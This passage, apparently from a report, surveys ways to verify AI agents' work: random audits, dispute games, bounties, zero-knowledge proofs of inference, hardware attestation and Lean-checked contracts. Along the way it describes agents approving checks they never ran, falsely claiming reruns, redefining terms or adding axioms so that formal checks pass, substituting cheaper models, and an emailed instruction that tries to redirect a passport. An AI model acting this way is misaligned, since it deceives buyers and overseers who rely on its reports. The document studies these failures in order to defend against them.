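a<sub>j</sub> = φ(Σ w<sub>ij</sub> a<sub>i</sub>)

The *w*<sub>ij</sub> are weights and φ is a fixed function. The seller commits to all its activations. The auditor picks an output neuron at random, asks for its activation and those of the neurons feeding into it, and checks that they satisfy the equation. It then moves to one of those neurons and repeats the check until it reaches the input.

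Following a path works better than checking scattered neurons. Anchuri and colleagues found that cheating usually shows up only in the later layers, so a scattered check often misses it. A path always connects the claimed output to the actual input. The seller can produce the evidence in milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof takes minutes.

In tests on an image classifier and on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the check caught every substituted model that behaved very differently from the promised one. Several attempts to forge convincing activations also failed. But the formal argument covers only substituted models, and Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up some certainty for speed, so it is best suited to repeated audits. If one audit had only a 5% chance of catching a cheat, 60 independent audits would catch it about 95% of the time. Auditing other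 reviews doesn't help a buyer who needs to be sure about one particular review.

### When the checker can't get the model or the input

A checker needs the model's weights to repeat a computation. Open-weight models have public weights, but the companies behind the strongest closed models keep theirs secret. A company could publish a hash of its weights, but only people who have the weights could check them against it. Yao and colleagues suggest that authorised verifiers could rerun closed models under a contract or regulation. Everyone else would then have to trust those verifiers and whoever chose them. Alternatively, the company could supply a succinct proof or a statement signed by secure hardware.

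*Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that needs only the nodes' answers. It is meant for Gaia, a network in which groups of nodes are supposed to run the same model. Validators send every node in a group the same questions, convert the answers into embeddings and look for outliers. In a test with three models, 20 questions and 25 answers to each question, the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within one model's answers.

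That ratio makes the method look better than it is, because the paper defines the distance as a total over the embedding's 1,536 dimensions but the scatter as an average per dimension. On the same scale, the distance is only about 0.8 to 1.7 times the scatter. Averaging 25 answers may still separate the models, but a single answer is much weaker evidence of which model wrote it. The method also assumes that most nodes in a group are honest, because if most secretly switched to the same cheap model, the honest nodes would be the outliers.

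Disputes can also help a buyer compare two models without anyone inspecting their internals. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes a buyer who wants to know which model is more accurate but can check very few answers, perhaps because each check requires a laboratory experiment. Two rival experts report what the models predict and what the experiments show. If their reports differ, the buyer checks one point of disagreement and from then on believes the expert who was right. One check is enough if at least one expert is honest. This method can show which model is better on average, but not which model produced a particular review.

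The checker also needs the agent's complete input, which includes the buyer's request, the developer's hidden instructions, the files the agent opened, the web pages it read and the random seed. Web pages change, so the seller has to save copies when the agent reads them. With a full record, even long tasks are manageable to check. If an agent wrote 200,000 tokens during a job, a dispute game would need 18 rounds to find the first disputed token and, for a model like Qwen3-8B, another 13 to find the disputed operation.

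But the checker has to see that record. The software firm in the earlier example would have to give its unreleased code to a second stranger to find out which model the first one used.

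## Getting agents to do the checking

A dispute game needs only one honest checker, but that checker has to rerun the work or there will be no dispute. Rerunning costs money and nearly always confirms that the seller was honest, and each agent benefits just as much if another agent does it.

Bitcoin's own miners have skipped checks for this reason. On 4 July 2015 a stricter rule about signatures took effect, and a small miner that hadn't upgraded soon produced a block that broke it. Miners with roughly half of the network's computing power had announced they would enforce the rule, but they built on that block without fully checking it. The invalid chain grew to six blocks before the valid chain overtook it, and several large miners lost more than $50,000 of income. A week later, Wilcox (2015) explained on a Bitcoin developers' mailing list that if checking a block costs anything and all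 the other miners do it, a single miner gains by skipping the check.

### The verifier's dilemma

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues named this problem the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). They studied currencies such as Ethereum, where a block can contain programs that take substantial computation to run. A miner that runs them all falls behind in the race for the next block, while one that skips them may build on a block that others reject. Luu and colleagues concluded that rational miners have good reason to accept unchecked blocks.

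The forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* summarizes the objection of Felten, one of Arbitrum's designers, to paying checkers a bounty for catching cheats: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." If the bounty deterred all cheating, checkers would earn nothing and leave, and cheating would become profitable again.

Suppose a check costs *c* and a checker earns a bounty *R* for each cheat it catches. If sellers cheat on a fraction *q* of jobs, a check brings in *qR* on average, so checking pays only when

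q > c/R

A seller gains *g* by cheating unnoticed and loses a stake *S* if caught. If checkers look at a fraction *v* of jobs, cheating earns (1 − *v*)*g* − *vS* on average, so the seller does at least as well by staying honest when

v ≥ g/(g + S)

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If checkers always look, sellers stop cheating, and then checkers have no reason to look. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomizes at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. Conway and colleagues derive such an equilibrium for opML, and Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, reach the same conclusion about systems that reward checkers only for catching cheating.

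Suppose a check costs $0.01, catching a cheat earns a $10 bounty, and a seller gains $0.05 by cheating undetected but loses a $10 stake if caught. Sellers then cheat on one job in 1,000, and checkers examine about one in 200. Over a million jobs, that makes 1,000 cheats and 4,975 checks, but the checkers catch only about five of the cheats. They spend about $50 on checks and collect about $50 in bounties. Sellers gain about $50 from undetected cheats and lose about $50 in stakes.

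Raising the stake alone doesn't reduce cheating. With a stake of $1,000, checking one job in 20,000 is enough to make sellers indifferent between cheating and doing the job honestly, so checkers look less often and sellers still cheat on one job in 1,000. A larger bounty does reduce cheating, but if a check costs one cent, it would take a $10,000 bounty to get cheating down to one job in a million, and no bounty gets it to zero.

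The stake matters more when the seller has a reason to cheat other than saving on computing. If a false security review would release a $1 million payment, a $10 stake deters the seller only if checkers examine 99.999% of jobs.

Checkers have another reason to check if a false result would hurt them. In Conway and colleagues' version, a checker who would lose *L* starts checking when the cheating rate exceeds *c*/(*R* + *L*). For a buyer who stands to lose $1,000, that threshold is about one job in 100,000. But many buyers can't run the model themselves, and people who rely on the result a year later can't check it before the deadline for disputes.

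### Planted errors and jackpots

Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation from Ethereum, makes sellers deliberately submit a wrong result about once in every 1,000 tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever notices. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) rejects paying for every check because a checker could collect the fee without looking. In the example above, a $10 jackpot covers the one-cent cost of each check on average. A slightly larger jackpot makes checking profitable even if no seller ever cheats.

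The seller first commits to two results, one correct and one wrong. A secret number the seller fixed in advance, combined with the hash of the next block, determines which one it presents. Checkers learn whether an error was planted only after deciding whether to challenge the result. If it was, the seller also reveals the correct result, so the buyer still gets what it paid for.

Getting agents to check is expensive. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that buyers would pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, so a 50-cent security review would carry a tax of $2.50 to $25. The tax is this high partly because they want several checkers for each task. If checkers choose tasks at random and each task gets five honest checkers on average, the chance that no honest checker picks a given task is less than 1%.

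Jackpots also attract people who want the money without doing the work. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's example, a seller who stakes 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) could submit a wrong result, challenge it under another name and collect an expected jackpot of 1,000 ether. Truebit therefore requires stakes larger than the expected jackpot.

A checker could also claim the same jackpot under many names. To prevent this, Truebit limits the total payout for *k* claims to

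J / 2<sup>k−1</sup>

where *J* is the full jackpot. One claim on a $10,000 jackpot pays $10,000, two claims share $5,000, and five share $625, so nobody gains by adding a name.

But under the same rule, an attacker who finds a planted error can claim it a hundred times, which leaves almost nothing of the jackpot to share. Honest checkers who expected a large payout get discouraged and leave, and the attacker can then submit a false result of its own. Teutsch and Reitwießner's defence is for checkers to keep choosing tasks at random, so that the attacker can't tell which ones will go unchecked, but this works only if enough checkers stay.

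Planted errors also have to look like real ones. This is easy for execution claims, because a checker can't tell a wrong hash from a right one without rerunning the computation. But agents that judge written security reviews might learn what planted mistakes look like and search only for those.

### Sellers that report themselves

Ordinary bounties have a similar weakness when agents can create new names at no charge. Suppose a caught seller's whole $10 stake goes to whoever reports the fraud. A seller that sees a checker about to expose it can report itself first under a second name and get the $10 back. The seller loses only the five cents it hoped to gain, and the honest checker isn't paid for its work.

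If the seller can always report first, its real loss is *S* − *R*, and the checking rate needed to deter it becomes

g / (g + S − R)

With *R* equal to *S*, this is 100%. The usual remedy is to destroy ("burn") part of the stake or otherwise keep it from the reporter. Truebit gives challengers at most half. In the example, paying the reporter $5 and burning $5 lowers the required checking rate to about 1%. But halving the bounty also doubles the cheating rate at which checking becomes profitable, from one job in 1,000 to one in 500.

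### Random audits

Another approach takes the decision to check away from the checkers. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) proposes a protocol in which software selects jobs at random for an audit and assigns a random server to repeat each one. The auditor earns the same fee whether or not it finds a fraud, so audits don't become less frequent when sellers behave well. In the example above, auditing slightly more than one job in 200 makes honesty the better choice and increases the computing by only about 0.5%.

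In Zhang and Wang's own example, the stake is worth 150 times the cost of a job, and an audit rate of 0.735% is enough even if the seller controls a tenth of the servers. They calculate that with a bounty of 100 times the cost of a check, 0.98% of jobs would contain undetected fraud. With the $10 bounty used earlier, the rate would be about 0.1%.

Auditors who collude with the seller are the main weakness. If they make up a share *r* of the servers, only a fraction 1 − *r* of the audits can expose a fraud, so the audit rate has to rise to compensate.

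| Share of servers allied with the seller | Audit rate needed in the example |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 50% |

An owner who can register servers freely could reach the bottom rows cheaply, so selection has to depend on stake or something else that costs money. Allied auditors can also copy the seller's result when it is correct and collect the fee without doing the audit.

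Zhang and Wang assume that servers that cheat without colluding never produce matching results, which is doubtful for AI models. Their protocol gives both servers the same random seed and makes their arithmetic identical, so two servers that independently substitute the same cheaper model will produce the same text and pass the audit.

Such cheating could become the norm. Suppose each server receives 1.2 cents, the promised model costs one cent to run, and the cheaper one costs 0.2 cents. If everyone else uses the cheaper model, an auditor that also uses it keeps one cent. An auditor that runs the promised model exposes the fraud but keeps only 0.2 cents, because the protocol pays nothing extra for exposing it. A bonus for exposing a mismatch would fix this, and random selection would make it hard for sellers to claim the bonus themselves.

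When results do differ, all the nodes vote on who cheated, and two-thirds of them must agree to reach a verdict. A dispute game could avoid that vote. Either way, more than 99% of buyers in Zhang and Wang's example receive a result that nobody has repeated. Zhang and Wang argue that buyers can rely on it immediately because a rational server wouldn't cheat, but this depends on accurately estimating how much a server could gain by cheating.

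### Showing that the check took place

If sellers are honest 99.9% of the time, a checker that approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time. It can also wait for another checker's verdict and repeat it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no payment scheme can produce an equilibrium in which sellers and checkers always act honestly. Checkers have to supply something they could get only by checking.

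Conway and colleagues' solution is the attention challenge. The seller keeps its result secret and publishes only a hash of the result combined with its own address. Each checker reruns the job and hashes its result with its own address. If that hash falls below a threshold, the checker must respond before the seller reveals the result, or pay a penalty. A checker that skips the job doesn't know whether it has to respond. If the chance of having to respond is *p*, the penalty is *G* and the check costs *c*, doing the work is the better choice when *pG* is greater than *c*. For a one-cent check and a chance of one in 1,000, the penalty must exceed $10.

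The result has to be hard to guess, as a long text is. If it were only "safe" or "unsafe", a checker could skip the work, hash its address with the more likely word, and respond whenever the hash fell below the threshold.

*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) also makes each checker's proof different. A checker produces its proof by combining its secret key with a hash of the computation's full trace. Other checkers who have run the computation can verify the proof, but they can't submit it as their own. However, someone with ten keys can still run the computation once and produce ten valid proofs.

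Sheng and colleagues found that their scheme would fail if all the checkers agreed to use the same made-up trace. The checkers could put deposits into a smart contract that fines anyone who breaks the agreement, and each would then earn more than by doing the work. The agreement needs every checker to join, since one outsider could expose it. Sheng and colleagues also add a reward for members who secretly report the agreement, and conclude that nobody would then start one. Alternatively, one checker could do the work and sell the trace to the others for less than the work would cost them. The buyers would risk their stakes, because the seller has an incentive to invent the trace and keep their payment.

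*VeriLLM* (2025) adapts this kind of evidence to language models. A checker runs the model on the seller's text and commits to a hash of the numbers the run produces. It learns which of those numbers it has to reveal only after it has committed. Requests for checks also look the same as ordinary requests, so a server can't save effort on the checks alone. Yuan and colleagues have validators in the Gaia network encrypt their findings for a set time so that others can't copy them early. But the network's governing organisation still has to approve the validators.

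### Attackers who want to get paid

The "game of coding" deals with networks where most participants are dishonest. It comes from coding theory, the mathematics of recovering data from partly wrong copies. Classical methods need honest participants to outnumber dishonest ones by some margin. *Game of Coding* (2024) instead assumes that attackers want the buyer to accept their data, preferably with a large error. A tutorial with the same main title, *Game of Coding* (2026), notes that many networks reward only accepted contributions.

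The buyer announces an acceptance rule first, and the attacker chooses its best response. Suppose two servers estimate the same number. The honest server is always within 1 of the truth, and the buyer averages the two reports if they differ by no more than 4. An attacker that reports a number 100 too high gets nothing. To be accepted, it has to stay within 4 of the honest report, so the average can't be more than 3 from the truth. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) extends this tradeoff between acceptance and error from single numbers to lists of numbers.

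Extra identities don't help the attacker here. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026) describes this as essential for open networks, where one person may run most of the nodes. A vote would fail under the same conditions. The method also accepts approximate results, so it can tolerate rounding differences between graphics chips.

However, it needs a good description of the attacker. Someone who wants to stop the buyer from getting any answer can send nonsense and accept the rejection. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) acknowledges that earlier versions assumed the buyer knew how much the attacker valued acceptance and error, which buyers usually don't know.

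A small distance between two outputs also doesn't guarantee similar effects. An error of 3 degrees in a temperature forecast may be harmless, but changing one character in a program can create a vulnerability, and "safe" and "unsafe" differ by two letters. Using embeddings to compare meanings instead of characters doesn't reliably solve this. Yuan and colleagues gave two nodes the same model but different reference material, one about Paris and the other about London. The average distance between their answers was 0.086, smaller than the 0.156 between two Google models answering general questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may make meaningfully different answers look similar. For text and code, an attacker could therefore stay within the buyer's limit and still do serious harm.

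### When the checker is a language model

All these schemes assume that a checker does whatever pays best. If the checker is an AI agent, the fee and the stake belong to its owner, while the agent's behaviour depends on its training and instructions. The owner still faces the verifier's dilemma, because it pays for the computing and can tell the agent to skip checks. But the agent may be more or less diligent than is most profitable for its owner.

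In DeepMind's September experiment, agents audited the shared library and tried to stop the fraud although nobody paid them. Teutsch and Reitwießner had thought it unrealistic to count on even one participant donating computing power to a large public system. An agent trained to be careful could keep checking even when cheating is so rare that bounties don't cover the cost of checking.

Other agents vouch for checks they haven't made, as many of Cahyono's pairs did when they approved work without seeing the complete log. An unexplained fine didn't stop them, but naming the violation sharply reduced this in one model. The equilibrium formulas can't account for the difference, because in them a fine has the same effect whether or not anyone explains it.

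Agents may also defer to an earlier verdict without any financial reason, as most of Hu and colleagues' verifiers did with automatic test results. Keeping verdicts secret at first therefore helps even if no agent is trying to save money.

An agent can write "I reran the model and the results match" without running anything, so a network shouldn't accept that statement as evidence. For execution claims, ordinary software can run the model and submit the numbers *VeriLLM* requires, whatever the agent says. This works less well when the check consists of reading and judging, because software can record that an agent opened a file but not how carefully the agent considered it.

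Planted errors can at least measure how often an agent skips checks, whatever its motive. An agent that skips one check in ten at random has a 90% chance of examining any given planted error. Even if it notices every error it examines, it has less than a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row. At Truebit's rate of one planted error per 1,000 tasks, though, an agent would have to handle about 29,000 tasks to encounter that many.

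## Proofs that each agent can check alone

Audits, bounties and planted errors are ways to get agents to do checks that take about as much computation as the original work. If a check took a few seconds on an ordinary computer, each agent could run it itself, without needing a fee or a majority. Bitcoin's full nodes check signatures this way. A seller can make an AI model's output almost as easy to check, but must do extra work and deliver evidence with the answer.

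### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and a checker can test a product without repeating the multiplication. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for doing this in the 1970s.

Suppose matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the seller's version, *C*, has (43, 51) as its second row. The checker picks random numbers, say *r* = (3, 10), and multiplies them first by *B* and then by *A*:

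B · r = (5·3 + 6·10, 7·3 + 8·10) = (75, 101)

A · (75, 101) = (277, 629)

If *C* were correct, multiplying it by *r* would give the same result. Instead it gives

C · r = (19·3 + 22·10, 43·3 + 51·10) = (277, 639)

so the checker rejects the claim. This error could have escaped only if the second random number had been 0. In general, take any wrong entry in *C*. Whatever the other random numbers are, only one value of the number that multiplies this entry makes the errors in its row cancel out. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p* and the checker chooses among all *p* values, a wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

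For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications, and the test takes about 50 million. But the seller must commit to *C* before learning *r*. A seller who knew that *r* would be (3, 10) could claim (53, 47) as the second row, because 53·3 + 47·10 is also 629.

### Turning a network into equations

Freivalds' test still requires the checker to have the weights, and it covers only the matrix multiplications in a language model's computation. A *succinct proof* deals with both problems. The seller publishes a commitment to the weights, translates the model's computation into equations between whole numbers, and proves that all the equations hold.

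Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, does this for models with about 30 billion parameters. To divide 1,003 by 8 and round the result, for example, the seller supplies a quotient of 125 and a remainder of 7, and proves that

1,003 + 4 = 8 · 125 + 7

and that the remainder lies between 0 and 7. (The 4 makes the division round to the nearest whole number.) Only one quotient meets both conditions, so the seller has no freedom in how it rounds, and the rounding differences that complicate reruns can't arise.

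Exponentials and similar functions don't reduce to short equations, so the seller and the checker use a fixed table of inputs and outputs, and the seller proves that every pair it used is in the table. Running 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model requires about 108 billion of these lookups.

The equations hold modulo a prime, which in Sable is 2,130,706,433. Numbers that reach it wrap round to 0, so a cheat might satisfy an equation that is false in ordinary arithmetic. A similar overflow let someone create 184 billion bitcoins in 2010. Solberg proves limits on every quantity in the equations, so that none can grow large enough to wrap.

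### How a few rounds settle a huge sum

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and a proof system can also combine the other equations into large sums. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sumcheck, the standard way to check such a sum without adding it up.

Take the formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*. Its values for the four combinations of 0 and 1 are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. A seller proves this total as follows:

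1. The seller adds up over *y* and sends the resulting formula in *x*, which is 7*x* + 1. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The formula gives 36, so the seller now has to show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 36.
3. The seller sends *f*(5, *y*), which is 16*y* + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26, and they add up to 36.
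4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 7, for which this formula gives 122. It computes *f*(5, 7) from the original formula and also gets 122.

A seller who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different formula in the first step, perhaps 8*x* + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the checker's random number almost certainly gives a false value, here 41 instead of 36. The seller must then defend another false claim, which the checker can test directly in the last step.

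Checking a sum of 2<sup>40</sup> terms takes 40 rounds, the same number as narrowing a dispute over 2<sup>40</sup> steps by repeated halving, but no rival has to object. If the formulas the seller sends have degree at most *d*, the probability that the checker accepts a false total after *v* rounds is at most *vd* divided by the number of possible values for each challenge the checker chooses. Sable chooses its challenges from about 2<sup>124</sup> values.

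In a neural network, the last step of a sumcheck requires a value that depends on the previous layer and the weights. The seller proves the previous layer's part with another sumcheck, and repeats this for each earlier layer back to the input, which the checker has. For the weights, the seller *opens* the commitment by proving what value the committed numbers give at the random point, without sending them all. Sable uses an error-correcting code that doubles the length of the data and makes the encoded versions of any two different originals differ in more than half of their positions. A modest number of random spot checks will therefore expose a change to even a single weight.

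The seller can build the whole proof without the checker present, by taking each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, and anyone can check the proof later. A dishonest seller might keep altering its messages until the hash produced numbers that helped it cheat, so Sable also requires a proof of work of about a billion guesses. Counting that work, Solberg puts the soundness error, roughly the chance that a single attempt to cheat succeeds, at 2<sup>−103</sup>.

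### What proofs cost in late 2026

Until recently, proofs of this kind were practical only for small models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported proving times. zkGPT takes 21.8 seconds to prove one inference with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. DeepProve proves whole generated texts, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a model with 270 million parameters. In 2024, zkLLM took more than 13 minutes for a larger model. Two systems released in November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve and MoonMath's Sable, are much faster.

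| System | Model and parameters | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | under 200 kB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | about 18.8 MB per request |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB |

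Each of these ran on a single graphics chip, but they didn't all use the same chip. Per parameter and token, zkLLM's proofs take 40 to 64 times as long as Sable's Qwen2.5 proofs, partly because Sable ran on newer hardware.

Solberg's software runs the model on 4,096 tokens in 1.86 seconds, and the proof takes about 50 times as long. For the longer text, the proof takes 41 times as long as the run. Standard software that runs the model in 8-bit precision is faster, and the proof for the shorter text takes about 90 times as long as that run. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Arun and colleagues' 2025 figure of at least 10,000 times is therefore out of date for these systems.

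Whether a factor of 50 is too much depends on how many agents want to check the work. Proving a 50-cent security review would add about $25. Nine agents could each rerun the review for a total of $4.50, so a small group with access to the model should repeat the work instead. A thousand reruns would cost about $500, while the seller needs to make the proof only once. Each checker then spends 19 seconds verifying it on one ordinary processor core, which is slower than the original run but requires neither a graphics chip nor a copy of the weights.

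Other developers are trying to shrink the proof or make it work with existing services. The startup Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, a little faster than Sable's 44, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable currently limits the text to 16,000 tokens and calls its benchmarks alpha results. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can work at once, and links the layers by publishing a hash of the data passed between them.

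Text length is a serious limit for agents. Sable ran out of memory on a text of 32,000 tokens, and an agent on a long task may read and write several hundred thousand. Someone would have to split the task into pieces and prove that each piece starts where the last one ended.

### What a valid proof of inference establishes

The checker learns that the committed model, given this input, produced this output. In Sable, the proof covers every generated token and the point where the text stops. The seed for random choices depends on a number the client supplies, so a seller can't generate a hundred reviews and deliver the most reassuring one with a valid proof. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, each FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest after a given text, and doesn't check random sampling.

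FlashProve hides the weights, so it can be used with closed models. Sable's proofs expose some information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

If the weights are secret, the commitment shows only that the model hasn't changed. A company could commit to a weak model and advertise it as a strong one, and every proof would still be valid. Liang and colleagues rely on a trusted registrar to validate what a publisher registers, and they state that their protocol doesn't guarantee correct registration or model quality. A commitment does help against *fairwashing*, which Anchuri and colleagues describe as showing auditors an unbiased model while serving users a biased one. If the auditor's and the user's proofs use the same commitment, both were dealing with the same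 model.

The proved model also differs slightly from the one its developers released. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions, and it scores 81.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with the original's 83.2%. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this difference by proving the computation as commercial services already run it. The design also covers hidden prompts without disclosing them. So far, its full proof takes 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

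None of these systems tests whether the answer is right. A model trained to approve its own developer's code would still get valid proofs, because the training is in the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the technique as a defence against someone secretly swapping the model or tampering with its reply, and a valid proof is enough for that purpose.

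### Opening one random path

Statistical proofs take far less computation because they leave out the equations. The audit by Anchuri and colleagues checks the model's activations along only one random path. The argument for trusting one path is that models with substantially different outputs must also differ in their internal activations.

If a substitute model differs from the promised one in many places, its activations will fail to match the promised weights along almost any path. But a seller who invents activations to fit a chosen output might confine the inconsistencies to a few places that a path is unlikely to reach. This method has no error-correcting code to spread those inconsistencies through the data, so it depends on them being widespread already.

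Anchuri and colleagues attempted forgeries without success, including one that used gradient descent, the usual technique for training networks, to search for activations that fit. But they have no proof that a better attack is impossible. The opened activations also reveal something about the model, so a company with secret weights would need an additional method to hide them.

### Chips that sign for their own code

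A trusted execution environment provides evidence of which program is running, while the model runs at close to its normal speed. The chip maker gives each chip a private signing key and certifies the matching public key. When the seller starts a program in the protected part of the chip, the hardware hashes the code. A buyer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a statement containing both this number and the hash. The buyer checks the signature and the maker's certificate, then compares the hash with that of the program it expects. This procedure is called *remote attestation*.

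With attestation, the buyer can encrypt its unreleased code so that only the attested program can read it, whereas a rerun would require showing the code to a second stranger. The same program can record which files the agent opened and which web pages it fetched. Allen and colleagues point out that such a program can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

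Attestation is vulnerable when a dishonest seller owns the machine. Two attacks published in October 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, used inexpensive equipment connected to a server's memory to extract the keys that Intel chips use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation for a program that never ran. Chip makers generally don't promise to prevent physical attacks. A seller that rents a server in a cloud company's building can't easily attach such equipment, but the buyer then has to trust the cloud company as well.

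Even if nobody can break a chip, its maker decides which keys count as genuine, so it could certify a key held by ordinary software and the buyer would see no difference. The maker can also withdraw certificates and exclude a seller from the market. No participant in Bitcoin has that power. Xia and colleagues make the same comparison with succinct proofs, whose guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions and not on a chip vendor.

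Attestation is still the most practical option for many execution claims. A seller is unlikely to dismantle a server to fake a review worth 50 cents, but the attack would be cheap relative to a $1 million payment.

### Proofs of the answer

All the evidence so far concerns how the seller produced the output. For some answer claims, the seller can prove that the answer is correct, so it doesn't matter which model found it.

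Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the axioms and from earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Using the platform Prove2Me, Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to produce the first computer-verified proof of the theorem, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about five months to read at one line a second without stopping.

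Anyone with a large enough computer can run the kernel to check the proof, without reading the proof or relying on the word of Anthropic or anyone else.

The same arrangement lets agents build on each other's work. Prove2Me keeps a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, and people and agents can work on different branches at once. The Fermat proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems, and an agent can use any of them without knowing who proved it.

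Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures about whole-number sequences and allowed up to $50 for each attempt. The best model on the full set proved or disproved 30% of them. For the other 70%, the checks showed only that the model had not submitted a valid proof. Likewise, an agent's failure to prove that some code is safe does not show that the code is unsafe.

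### What a formal proof leaves to trust

A flaw in the checker can let false proofs through, as DeepMind's agents demonstrated in their September experiment. The usual protection is to check proofs again with a second kernel written by someone else. Lwin (2026) did this for two large software proofs in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, so a bug would have gone unnoticed only if it affected both kernels.

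The statement is harder to protect, because the kernel can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Lwin warns about agents that redefine a term. The greatest element of a set has to belong to the set and be at least as large as every other element. If an agent redefines "greatest" to mean only "belongs to", it can prove that 3 is the greatest element of {3, 7, 12}, and the theorem will look unchanged. An agent can also add a convenient axiom. Checkers therefore compare the submitted statement and its definitions with a trusted copy and list every axiom the proof uses.

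These checks can change the results. Without Lwin's framework, Claude Opus 5 passed all 100 software-verification tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 when Lwin allowed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The code supplied with a task can contain unproved steps, so the agent may not have caused all of these failures.

Somebody still has to write the trusted copy. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the most persistent errors in Claude's definitions concerned the order of "for every" and "there is". "For every lock there is a key that opens it" allows each lock to have its own key, while "there is a key that opens every lock" requires a master key. The two are easy to confuse when written in symbols. Fermat's Last Theorem takes only a line or two to state, and any mathematician can check that those lines are right. But a buyer who wants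 proof that a login page is secure first has to spell out what "secure" means, and the proof won't cover anything that definition leaves out.

The third thing to protect is the computer that runs the check. Lean can execute arbitrary code while it compiles a file, so code in a stranger's proof might tamper with the checker or with the buyer's other files. Adamczewski keeps the agent, the compiler and the final check in three separate containers without network access. Adamczewski says this setup still requires trusting the program that compares the statements, the kernel, and the isolation between the containers.

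The choice of comparison program can also affect the result. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's solutions with a second comparison program, the count fell from 147 to 144. The second program rejected solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two that the first had rejected only because it ran out of resources.

### Contracts that require a proof for every action

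*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies formal proofs to an agent's actions. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Before each use of a tool, it must supply a Lean proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.

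In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may spend up to €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. The agent then books an approved hotel for €900, which leaves €1,100. For the next booking, with a maximum price of *m* euros, part of what it has to prove is that

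900 + m ≤ 2,000

Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock blocks this too, without having to recognise the email as an attack. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has arrived, the Airlock pays the agency €300, and the family can't withhold the money.

This solves part of the problem with conduct claims. The family doesn't have to trust the agent's report that it stayed within budget, because the Airlock would have blocked any payment that broke the limit. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's rules hold for every agent, including a malicious one. The Airlock doesn't check the agent's reasons, so the agency could still steer the family towards the more profitable of two approved hotels.

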